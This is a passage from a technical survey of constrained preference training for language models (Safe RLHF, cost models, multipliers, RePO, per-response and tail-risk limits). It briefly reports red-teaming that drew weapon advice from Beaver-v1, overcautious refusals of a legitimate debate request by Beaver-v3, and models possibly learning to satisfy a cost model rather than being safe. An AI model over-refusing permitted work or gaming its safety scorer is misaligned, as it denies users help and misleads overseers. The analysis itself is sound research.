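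The main theorem covers exact updates over all possible distributions of responses. It assumes that some policy meets every constraint with some margin, that the scores are bounded, and that the starting model gives every response a probability above some fixed minimum. Under these assumptions, the sum of the last policy's divergence from the optimal policy and the squared error in the multipliers shrinks by a constant factor in every round. Language models give every response a positive probability, but the minimum is tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^470 possible responses of 100 fragments, so the minimum can't exceed about 10^−470.

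For a model with a limited set of weights, the guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues also assume that some setting of the weights meets the constraints with some margin, that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the log-probabilities, and that each update is within a fixed error of the exact one. The last policy then ends up in a neighborhood of the optimum whose size depends on the update error and the minimum probability.

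The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter reproduction of Alpaca, about 27,000 training prompts, and existing models for scoring helpfulness and harm. The step sizes were deliberately set large enough to make ordinary primal-dual training unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version became less safe by the end of training. The optimistic version also scored higher on test prompts for both helpfulness and safety.

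Although Li and colleagues' analysis uses predictions for both the policy and the multiplier, their experiment trained the policy with standard PPO and applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier. ReLOAD shows that optimism on one side is not always enough, but that result concerns problems in general, and the KL penalty adds its own damping, so the one-sided correction could still work. Neither proof explains why the experiment succeeded, however. The experiment also used the same scoring models for training and evaluation, and it did not establish whether the correction helps at step sizes where ordinary training is already stable.

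## Training a language model under a harmfulness limit

A group at Peking University brought constrained training to chatbots in October 2023 by training a model to be helpful while limiting how harmful its answers could be. Their method, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), is named after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual term for preference training. Later work on limits for language models builds on this method, and much of it reuses the group's data and scoring models.

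### Two labels for each response

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some prompts. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a complete, well-organized answer is more helpful, but a refusal that warns about the legal risks is safer. Annotators asked only which response is better have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness, and they won't all do so in the same way.

Dai and colleagues therefore had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm: hate speech; discrimination; violence; financial and property crime; privacy violations; drugs and weapons; nonviolent unethical behavior; sexual content; controversial political topics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse. They marked a response safe only if it posed no risk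 in any category. Then they ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. A response that encourages lying and one that helps with terrorism would both be marked unsafe, so only the harmlessness ranking shows which is worse.

Annotators agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69 percent and 66.5 percent of judgments, respectively) than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7 percent). A model trained in the conventional way, on single preferences between the same first-round responses, became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than under Safe RLHF.

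### A cost model with a meaningful zero

The helpfulness rankings train a reward model R of the usual kind. The harm rankings and safety marks train a cost model C, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. For a pair of responses to one prompt in which y₁ is the more harmful, the training loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂)),

where s is +1 for a response that annotators marked harmful and −1 for one they marked safe. The first term shrinks as the score of the more harmful response pulls ahead, as in a reward model. The other two shrink as harmful responses move above zero and safe ones move below it. They amount to comparing each response with an imaginary one that lies exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. A score of 2 thus means that the cost model puts the probability of a harmful mark at about 88 percent.

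The safety marks fix the zero point, so Latham and Moharrami's warning that an absolute threshold is meaningless until someone chooses a zero doesn't apply here. The rankings matter too, because harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost. They explain that the rankings give training its direction, while the marks help balance the two goals.

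### From every response to the average

Dai and colleagues first write down the requirement they want:

maximize E[R(y, x)], subject to C(y, x) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y.

They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee safety for every possible response. Taken literally, the requirement is out of reach for any language model, since such a model gives even harmful text at least a tiny probability. They therefore replace it with a condition on the average:

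J_C = E[C(y, x)] + d ≤ 0.

Here d is added to the expected cost, so it has the opposite sign from d in J_C(π) ≤ d. The expected cost can be at most −d, so a larger d makes the limit stricter.

Dai and colleagues introduce d to control the probability of harmful responses, but an average does not determine that probability. An average of −3 could mean that every response scores −3, or that 30 percent score +11 and the rest −9. Later researchers therefore retested Safe RLHF response by response.

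### Updating the price

Training alternates between PPO steps on the language model and updates of the multiplier, as it does for robots. The update rule is different, however:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · J_C.

This is a gradient step on the logarithm of λ, with α as the learning rate. It multiplies λ by a positive factor, so λ can't become negative, even without clipping. If α is 0.01, λ is 1 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ rises by about 5 percent.

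The rule responds more slowly when the price is low. For small steps, each update changes λ by about αλ²J_C, and adding up the updates gives

sum of all excesses ≈ (1/λ₀ − 1/λ_K)/α.

Raising the price from 1 to 2 therefore takes about 50 units of accumulated excess, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 takes about 500. If the price has fallen during a long safe period, the model can exceed its limit for some time before the price rises again.

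The cost model's average score on a single batch is noisy, so Dai and colleagues use a moving average. This keeps one unusual batch from changing the Lagrange multiplier much, but it also delays the multiplier's response, which makes overshoot more likely.

They also had to decide where to put the KL penalty, because PPO-Lagrangian divides the combined score by 1 + λ. If the whole penalty were part of the reward, a high price would dilute it. They put half of it in the reward and half in the cost, which makes the combined score

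(R − λC)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) · log(π/π_ref).

The charge for drifting away from the starting model now has the same weight at every price.

### Three rounds of training

The experiment started from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, which produced about as many harmful responses as harmless ones. In each of three rounds, Dai and colleagues generated responses with the current model, collected labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the chatbot under the limit. They named the resulting models Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

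Before the second and third rounds, the researchers also did red-teaming, which means looking for prompts that draw harmful answers from the latest model. Beaver-v1, for instance, refused to name the ideal murder weapon but then discussed which knives and guns would suit different situations. In other attacks, the researchers asked the model to play a role, list the advantages of something harmful, or fit its answer into a fixed format. They added such prompts to the training set.

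| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost (−d) | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting price | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Learning rate of the price (α) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cost model: correct rankings | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% |
| Cost model: correct safe/unsafe marks | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% |

After the third round, annotators marked 2.45 percent of Beaver-v3's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, down from 53.08 percent for Alpaca-7B. Human judges also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Beaver-v3 scored 364 points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, leads of this size correspond to winning about 89 and 80 percent of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 245 and 268 points.

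The drop from 53 to 2 percent reflects the whole pipeline, not just the multiplier. Every round also brought new labels and newly trained scoring models, the later rounds added red-team prompts, and the limit became stricter after the first round. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so it resembled the attacks that the model had trained on.

Some refusals also went further than many users would want. Beaver-v2 answered a request to explain the advantages of restricting access to education, but Beaver-v3 refused it. A student preparing for a debate might reasonably make the same request.

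### Learned and fixed prices

To isolate the effect of learning the weight ν, Dai and colleagues trained models on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 0.5 and below favored helpfulness too strongly, and weights of 5 and above favored harmlessness too strongly. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but improved the model less than Safe RLHF did.

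In theory, a learned price should not have this advantage. By Everett's theorem, a model that fully maximizes R − νC has the highest reward among all models whose cost is no higher. If training includes a KL penalty, the same is true of the reward minus that penalty. A model trained with a learned price can therefore match a fully trained fixed-price model, but it can't beat it on both scores. The advantage must have come from the course of training or from the way GPT-4 judged the models.

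Both explanations are plausible. A learned multiplier can penalize harm heavily while the model is unsafe and lightly afterward, which may work better when a network is trained for only a limited number of steps. The fixed-weight formula also lacks the division by 1 + ν, so if the researchers applied it as written, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty negligible. The researchers also instructed GPT-4, when rating harmlessness, to expect more helpful information from responses that were already safe. Its harmlessness ratings therefore depended partly on helpfulness, which would count against overcautious models.

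The comparison shows a practical benefit of learning the weight during training. A designer using fixed weights has to train several models to find a good balance, and none of the seven attempts produced one as good as Safe RLHF's. Some other fixed weight might still have worked.

### A limit on a score

The limit applies to the cost model's score, which is only an estimate of harm. Dai and colleagues trained a unified cost model on data from all three rounds for use in evaluation. It identified the more harmful of two responses 70.44 percent of the time and correctly classified 85.83 percent of responses as safe or unsafe, so it scored about one in seven on the wrong side of zero. Annotators agreed on only two thirds of safety judgments, which may explain many of the ranking errors. The first round's cost model had classified over 95 percent of responses correctly, and the decline probably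 reflects harder cases from red-teaming.

These figures may understate the problem because they come from responses that people had already labeled. Training favors responses with high reward and low cost, including harmful ones that the cost model wrongly scores as safe.

Xinmeng Huang and colleagues prove a partial guarantee in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They measure the error in a cost model's estimate of the difference between two responses to the same prompt, averaged over responses from the starting model. If this error is ε, the trained model's true safety falls short of its target by at most a constant times ε. The result assumes that the true optimal policy also meets the limit under the estimated scores. The constant may be large because it has to cover responses that were rare before training and became common afterward.

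In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a policy against the worst scoring function within a set distance of the estimated one. They show that ordinary constrained training is a special case in which an opponent chooses only the multiplier. A designer who uses this method to protect against errors in the cost model needs some idea of how large those errors are.

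### Alternating with direct preference optimization

Training a language model with PPO takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. Several later methods replace it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses without reinforcement learning. For the best policy π_λ at a given price λ, r − λc equals β log(π_λ/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, so their difference in r − λc equals their difference in β log(π_λ/π_ref). DPO adjusts the language model until this second difference, passed through σ, predicts which response wins.

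In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) combine DPO with a changing price, λ. At each price, they score every response in a dataset of pairs as r_λ = r − λc, where r and c come from existing reward and cost models. They then draw a new winner for each pair, choosing y₁ over y₂ with probability σ(r_λ(y₁) − r_λ(y₂)). They run DPO on the relabeled pairs, measure the average cost of the resulting model, and adjust the price.

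With a limit of 0 on average cost, Liu and colleagues compared several models on 2,000 prompts, generating five responses to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO without a limit | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
| Constrained DPO, price 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Constrained DPO, price 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

At a price of 0.4, the model uses nearly its whole allowance, as complementary slackness requires of the best policy when the price is positive. Beaver-v1 is much safer than a limit of 0 requires, but it has given up most of its reward. The comparison of methods isn't entirely fair, because Beaver-v1 started from Alpaca-7B while the constrained DPO models started from the newer Llama 2. At a price of 0.4, the costs of individual responses have a standard deviation of 16.7, so many lie far above zero.

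Huang and colleagues object that this method requires retraining the language model for every new value of the Lagrange multiplier, and that its update does not stop the multiplier from falling below zero.

### Setting the price before training

To calculate the price for their one-shot method, Huang and colleagues used Alpaca-7B to generate 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the first-round Beaver models. They could reuse these scores to find the price for any other limit or KL penalty. They then trained the language model with DPO at the chosen price.

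The experiments tested eight targets for the improvement in average safety score, from −1.4 to 5.4. The measured improvements were close to the predictions and nearly met the targets. The calculated price stabilized with about 600 prompts, but it tended to be too high with fewer than 100 responses per prompt, especially for strict targets. This is probably because a strict target depends on very safe responses that the starting model rarely produces. If a small sample contains too few of them, reaching the target seems to require a higher price.

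A variant of the method needs no reward or cost model. It trains one language model for helpfulness and another for safety, then uses the changes in their log-probabilities as scores. This variant did slightly worse, mainly because those scores predicted people's preferences imprecisely.

Zhang and colleagues, who adjust the calculated price between rounds of training, also applied their method to two limits at once. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for helpfulness while requiring its harmlessness and humor scores to rise by set amounts. The model generally met both requirements across 14 combinations of these amounts. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when each score had to improve by 0.2, but fell by 0.02 when each had to improve by 1.0.

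### Applying the price during text generation

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. LARA first calculates a price, λ, from the model's responses to a small set of prompts. Raising the price never increases the average cost, so a binary search finds the right value. When a user later sends a prompt, the model writes several complete responses and returns the one with the highest r − λc, a procedure called best-of-N.

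LARA was tested on two models with 3 billion parameters. Models trained with a price below the calculated one exceeded the limit on average harmfulness, while those trained with a higher price met the limit but gave less helpful answers than they needed to. The calculated price for the Llama model was 0.6.

Other generation methods apply the score to each word fragment as the model writes it. Doing this exactly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text, which is impractical. Chittepu and colleagues therefore describe their price as only a heuristic for these methods.

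The calculated price provably approaches the right one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. The bound in the proof contains a factor of exp(4(R + ΛC)/β), where R and C are the largest possible reward and cost and Λ is the highest price in the search. If all three are 1 and β is 0.1, this factor is about 10^35, and the bound becomes useful only with more than 10^68 responses per prompt. So the evidence that a small sample is enough comes from the experiments.

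Chittepu and colleagues compared LARA with trained models on 1,024 test prompts, using the unified scoring models that the Peking group released. Safe RLHF gave the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N with the calculated price came second in some respects. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a version of DPO with a safety requirement, and about as harmless.

When GPT-4o-mini rated the same responses, changing the price made little difference to the ratings for best-of-N. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified scoring models. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini largely merges the two qualities, so its ratings can't show clearly how a method trades one for the other. They prefer the unified models, but those also make errors. Since so many experiments use the Beaver models for training, evaluation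 or both, a kind of harm that these models miss could go unnoticed in all of those experiments.

### Extending the limit to images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to models that answer questions about images. An image can make an innocent-looking question harmful. On the paper's dataset, one model gave unsafe responses to 3.6 percent of the questions without the image and to 27.6 percent with it.

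Annotators often focused on different parts of an image and disagreed about whether a response was safe. To make the labels more consistent, Ji and colleagues replaced the simple mark with grades of minor, moderate and severe harm. They found constrained training highly unstable with images and added what they call a budget bound to steady it. It was often hard to tell whether a failed run was due to the labels, the training settings or the constrained method itself. The final method improved safety by 34.2 percent and helpfulness by 34.3 percent.

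### Keeping reward models within their reliable range

Multipliers can also protect against errors in the reward model. Human ratings at first improve as the reward score rises, but beyond some point they get worse while the score keeps rising, a problem called overoptimization. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this problem in systems that add up the scores of several reward models. They set a constraint for each reward model at the point where its score stops being useful, and the multipliers serve as the weights in the sum.

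*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a single reward model. Its experimenters first trained without a KL penalty and compared the reward with a more trusted score to find the turning point. They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to its starting point while its reward reached that target, which we can call θ. With a multiplier μ, the objective is

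−KL(π ‖ π_ref) + μ(J_R(π) − θ).

For a positive μ, dividing the objective by μ gives ordinary preference training with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/μ. While the reward is below the target, μ rises, which weakens the penalty and lets the model move further from its starting point. Once the reward passes the target, μ falls and the stronger penalty pulls the model back. The method therefore adjusts the penalty's strength during training, which developers otherwise choose by hand.

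The turning points are harder to find with several reward models because they depend on how strongly the models' scores are correlated. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore also developed a method that searches for the turning points during a single training run. Both approaches need a better measure of quality to show where a score stops being reliable. Cost models can also become unreliable, so a limit of −3 makes a chatbot safer than a limit of 0 only if lower costs in that range still correspond to safer responses.

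### Use by AI companies

Dai and colleagues write that in 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic reported using red-team prompts in preference training, and that the approach behind Meta's Llama 2 required people to set the weights between reward and cost by hand. The experiments with harmfulness limits come mostly from universities and use open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They don't show whether any leading laboratory trains its commercial models with a learned multiplier.

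## What a limit on the average lets through

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to be safe but settled for a limit on the average cost. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem safety compensation, because very safe responses make up for unsafe ones in the average.

Their example has two prompts. The model's response to one has a cost of −10, and its response to the other has a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of 0 on the average cost even though its second response is unsafe. They call such a model expected safe. A critically safe model would keep the cost at or below 0 for every response to every prompt.

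### Why the multiplier stops helping

The multiplier can't correct this, because it responds only to the average. Under Safe RLHF's update rule, with a price of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, an average of −2.5 lowers the price by about 2.5 percent. The price would fall by the same amount if both responses cost −2.5. As it falls, training favors helpful but harmful responses more. The cost of the unsafe response could double to 10 without breaking the limit.

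A high price doesn't direct training toward the unsafe response either. Each response makes up half of the average, so at a price of λ, moving the safe response from −10 to −11 adds λ/2 to the Lagrangian before any lost reward is subtracted, and so does moving the unsafe one from 5 to 4. The change that gives up less reward therefore raises the Lagrangian more. If the model already refuses a prompt, a sterner refusal loses almost no helpfulness, while removing the dangerous details from a full answer may lose a lot.

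The scale of the cost score adds to the problem. In Dai and colleagues' cost model, the estimated probability that a response is marked harmful is 99.3 percent at a cost of 5, 0.7 percent at −5 and 0.005 percent at −10. Moving a refusal from −5 to −10 therefore removes less than one percentage point of risk, but it lowers the average score enough to offset a response that is almost certainly harmful. Averaging the probabilities instead of the scores gives about 50 percent for the two responses in the example.

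### Safe RLHF, response by response

To see how much this matters in practice, Peng and colleagues tested two models trained with Safe RLHF: Beaver-v1, which started from Alpaca-7B, and a model they trained themselves from Llama3.2-3B with a limit of 0. They also tested SACPO, which applies DPO in separate steps for helpfulness and safety, and their own method, RePO.

| Starting model and method | Change in average reward | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 |
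|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, no safety training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B, SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B, no safety training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B, SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
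| Llama3.2-3B, RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

Both Safe RLHF models had average costs far below the limit. Yet the same cost model, scoring the same responses, rated 9.4 percent of Alpaca-7B's and 23.3 percent of Llama3.2-3B's above zero, meaning unsafe. This gap comes from averaging alone. In the Llama run, the Lagrange multiplier could not fall below 1, so training kept penalizing harm after the average had met the limit, but nearly a quarter of the responses were still unsafe.

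The gap between the cost model and GPT-4 has a different origin. It concerns whether the score measures harm at all, so a limit on each response would not close it. We also can't work out the cost model's error rate from the two columns, because they cover different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the test prompts of the Safe RLHF dataset. The outside judge, a version of GPT-4 called GPT-4o, rated responses to 100 of those prompts and 418 from other collections, which covered malicious instructions, hateful content, controversial topics and physical safety. Peng and colleagues did not use the cost model on those 418 because it might be inaccurate there.

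They also instructed GPT-4o to give higher scores to responses that followed the user's instructions, so it may have marked down some bare refusals. For Alpaca-7B, the two measures already differed by 20 percentage points before safety training, and they differed by 39 after Safe RLHF. The gap would widen like this if the model had partly learned to satisfy the cost model rather than to be safe, but because the prompts differed, there could be other explanations.

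Peng and colleagues also ran a more direct test of safety compensation. They selected training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below 0, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. They trained the model with Safe RLHF and with RePO, repeating the runs with five random seeds. Safe RLHF had no average violation to correct and made the model no safer. They report that in the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. Runs on prompts where the average started near zero or above it gave consistent results.

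### Removing the credit for extra safety

RePO (rectified policy optimization) replaces each cost C with max(0, C), the rectified cost. Costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, and their average changes from −2.5 to +2.5. Because no rectified cost is negative, the average can be zero only if every response is safe. Requiring every response to be safe is therefore equivalent to setting a limit of 0 on the average rectified cost.

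At a penalty of λ, the policy maximizes

E[R − λ · max(0, C)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

After each batch, RePO adds a learning rate times the average rectified cost to the penalty λ. That average is never negative, so the penalty never falls, and it rises whenever a batch contains an unsafe response. Peng and colleagues cap the penalty to keep it from growing too large. On Alpaca-7B, they used a learning rate of 0.1 and kept the penalty between 1 and 15. With an average rectified cost of 2, the penalty would rise by 0.2 per update, going from 1 to 15 in 70 updates and staying there for the rest of training.

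PPO needs a further adjustment because it compares a response's cost with the model's usual cost on that prompt. If the usual cost is higher, the difference can be negative even for a harmful response, and setting negative values to zero would then remove the penalty for harm. RePO therefore uses each response's actual cost to classify it as safe or unsafe. It trains on reward alone for safe responses and on (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) for unsafe ones.

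RePO produced a larger share of safe responses than Safe RLHF on both starting models, and a higher average reward. Its average cost was also lower, even though RePO gives no credit for costs below zero. But on Alpaca-7B, the cost model still rated 3.9 percent of responses unsafe, and GPT-4o rated 28 percent unsafe, so the trained model is not critically safe.

Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of rectification, which they consider the main difference between the methods, but other things also differed. Beaver-v1 came from another group's training run. On Llama3.2-3B, they trained RePO with a policy learning rate 2.5 times that of Safe RLHF, and they list a reduced reward weight only for RePO. Part of the improvement may come from these settings.

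### Why no finite price is enough

Peng and colleagues call λ a penalty rather than a Lagrange multiplier because they expect strong duality (a zero duality gap) to fail for a limit on every response. The usual proof of strong duality needs Slater's condition, which requires that some policy has a margin below the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that this is a reasonable assumption for average limits, because a model could refuse harmful questions, at some loss of helpfulness. Latham and Moharrami rely on the same condition. Refusals provide the margin because their negative costs bring the average below zero, but negative costs also allow safety compensation. After rectification, even a perfectly safe model has an average cost of exactly 0 and so no margin.

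The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows what happens without that margin. With rectified costs, it makes each response's probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp((r − λ · max(0, c))/β).

A finite price makes unsafe responses less likely but never impossible, so it can't produce a policy that meets the limit. As the price goes to infinity, the probability of an unsafe response falls to zero and the probabilities of safe ones become proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β). If the starting model can give a safe response to every prompt, the resulting policy is the best critically safe policy. The bounds D(λ) approach its value but don't reach it at any finite λ, as with the robot that earned √v and had to stand still.

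That calculation allows any distribution over responses. Under mild assumptions, Kim, Kim and colleagues also found a closed-form solution to the original safety problem. Their method, SafeDPO, optimizes an equivalent objective directly. But a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't adjust each distribution separately, and the objective is not concave in those weights. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, warn that the network that maximizes the Lagrangian at the optimal Lagrange multipliers may therefore be very different from the solution of the constrained problem.

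### A price for each training example

A limit on the average produces a single multiplier, which applies equally to easy and hard prompts. Hounie and colleagues give every training example its own limit and multiplier. An example's multiplier rises while the example is over its limit and falls while it is below it. They use an augmented Lagrangian, whose squared penalty can close duality gaps that an ordinary Lagrangian leaves open.

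In their safety experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one. For each unsafe prompt, the model had to assign at least a set probability to a prewritten refusal. For each harmless prompt, it had to keep the refusal's probability below another threshold, so it could not meet the requirements by refusing everything.

With separate multipliers, 96 percent of responses to held-out prompts were harmless according to the unified Beaver cost model. With one multiplier for the average, 53 and 78 percent were harmless at two settings of the limit, and the 78 percent figure varied widely between runs. The model with separate multipliers also stayed closer to the helpful model, with a divergence of 0.2, compared with 0.37 and 5 for the single multiplier.

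Hounie and colleagues tested whether a stricter average limit would offer the same protection in a system that ranks text passages. Each example required a minimum lead for the relevant passage. Tightening the average limit did not remove the large violations on hard examples. Raising a fixed penalty reduced moderate violations but also left the large ones.

Strict limits can be too demanding when a training example is unusual or conflicts with the main task. Hounie and colleagues let each limit loosen, with a penalty proportional to the square of the loosening. At two penalty rates, the harmless share fell to 77 and 60 percent, but the model stayed even closer to the helpful one. Their multipliers apply only to training examples, and the limits cover one prewritten refusal rather than every response the model might write. Good behavior on new prompts still depends on how well the training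 generalizes.

### A fixed penalty with a certificate

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, abandon the learned multiplier altogether. They object that it needs constant tuning, makes training unstable and would have to differ from prompt to prompt. They add that its guarantees hold only for an average over training, which is of no use for a large network. Their objective, published in October 2025, uses a fixed λ:

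J_R − λ · max(0, J_C − d).

This formula averages the costs first and then rectifies the result. With a limit of 0, costs of −10 and +5 would incur no penalty because their average is −2.5, so the formula does not prevent safety compensation. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that they enforce safety only on average. They argue that a limit on each response would make training brittle by focusing it on the worst violation.

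The formula has an advantage over an ordinary fixed price. If the duality gap is zero, every policy satisfies J_R ≤ P* + λ*(J_C − d), where λ* is the best price. A policy that exceeds the limit by e then scores at most P* − (λ − λ*)e, which is less than the best feasible policy scores whenever λ is above λ*. The designer can therefore use any price above λ* and doesn't need to find λ* exactly. The formula also does not penalize policies below the limit.

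Pandit and colleagues' theorem can be applied without knowing λ*. If no reward exceeds R_max, setting λ to at least R_max/ε keeps the average within ε of the limit. For example, with a maximum reward of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the theorem requires λ to be at least 100. The proof implicitly assumes that rewards are not negative. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, the required λ doubles.

The theorem covers the exact optimum of the objective, which gradient training may not find. Pandit and colleagues also chose λ by experiment, without using R_max. When they fixed it at 30, all test responses fell in the safe region according to their cost model, but many became much less helpful. With values between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, remained unsafe. They concede that the right value depends on the task, so their method still needs tuning.

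They also replaced the cost model. They found that Safe RLHF's version reacts to alarming words and can score harmless answers about lock picking as unsafe. Their replacement is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses that people had marked safe or unsafe, and its scores run from 0 to 1. To separate the effects of the two changes, they trained models with each combination and asked people to judge the responses:

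| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New classifier | Learned multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New classifier | Fixed rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new objective alone raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points and the new cost model alone raised it by 11, while together they raised it by almost 30. Pandit and colleagues took the test prompts from their own collection, which also supplied the classifier's training data, so the test may favor their method. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges found the response from Pandit and colleagues' model less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455.

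One of their criticisms of Safe RLHF's cost model is weaker than it looks. They argue that as the number of responses grows, rankings outnumber safety marks and can push a safe response's score above zero, as happens in their example with five responses. But in Dai and colleagues' loss, each ranked pair comes with two safety marks, so the ratio of rankings to safety marks stays the same as the data grow. With that loss, the response in the example would score −0.45, which is on the safe side.

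Pandit and colleagues also tested both cost models on 1,000 labeled responses. Safe RLHF's model wrongly flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses, while Pandit's flagged 22. Safe RLHF's model was 58 percent accurate overall, although Dai and colleagues had reported at least 84 percent in every round. A different version of the model or a different cutoff might explain the difference.

### Where average limits make sense

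For some costs, the designer wants low values in some cases to offset high values in others. A robot that wears its joints more on one trip and less on the next may need the same maintenance as one that wears them evenly. A company with a monthly computing budget can spend more on a hard task if it spends less on easy ones. But refusing to give one person dangerous advice does not help another person who received it.

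A limit on the average is also much easier to check than a limit on every response. In the constrained DPO experiment with a price of 0.4, individual costs had a standard deviation of 16.7, so the average of 1,000 independent responses would have a standard error of about half a point. For limits on every response, *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) points out that a well-trained model may give an unsafe response only once in a million attempts, so testers who sample ten responses per prompt will probably never see one. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million responses without a failure.

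Errors in the cost model matter more when every response must pass. Suppose a response lies exactly on the border, and the cost model scores it at +2 half the time and −2 the other half. The errors cancel in an ordinary average. After rectification they average +1, so under RePO they would keep raising the penalty even if the model being trained had stopped giving harmful responses.

A model under that kind of pressure may learn to refuse anything that looks risky. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) deals with this by using different rewards for different prompts. The reward puts safety first on harmful prompts. For harmless prompts, it is the minimum of several scores, including usefulness, so a safe but useless refusal gets a low reward.

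If designers limit an average, it should be the average of something that can't go below zero, such as the probability of harm. An average of at most μ then guarantees that no more than a share μ/τ of responses can reach a threshold τ. With an average of 0.1, up to 10 percent of responses could have a value of 1 or more. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that any share below μ/τ is possible, and therefore limits the share directly.

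## Limits on rare harms, single episodes and estimation error

Suppose the goal-seeking robot may spend an average of 25 steps per episode in hazards. It spends 10 steps in hazards in 90 percent of episodes and 60 steps in 8 percent. In the other 2 percent, it gets stuck and spends 400. The average is 21.8, so the robot stays within the limit. A designer who worries about the 400-step episodes has to limit something other than the average.

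### How often and how badly

A chance constraint limits the probability that the cost C of an episode exceeds a threshold τ:

Pr(C > τ) ≤ α.

With τ at 25 and α at 5 percent, the robot fails, because 10 percent of its episodes cost more than 25.

A multiplier can still enforce this limit, because the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 25 is an expected value. The multiplier becomes a fixed penalty for each episode over the threshold, the same for a cost of 26 as for a cost of 400. Once an episode has passed 25, further cost adds no penalty, so the robot has no incentive to leave the hazard quickly.

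Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst few percent of outcomes. If β is the share that counts as worst, then

CVaR_β(C) = min over t of ( t + E[max(0, C − t)]/β ).

The best t is the cost at which the worst share begins. For the worst 5 percent of the robot's episodes, t is 60 and the CVaR is 60 + 0.02 × 340/0.05 = 196. If a designer limits the CVaR to 25, at most 5 percent of episodes can cost more than 25, so the robot also meets the chance constraint. The limit also restricts how much those episodes can cost.

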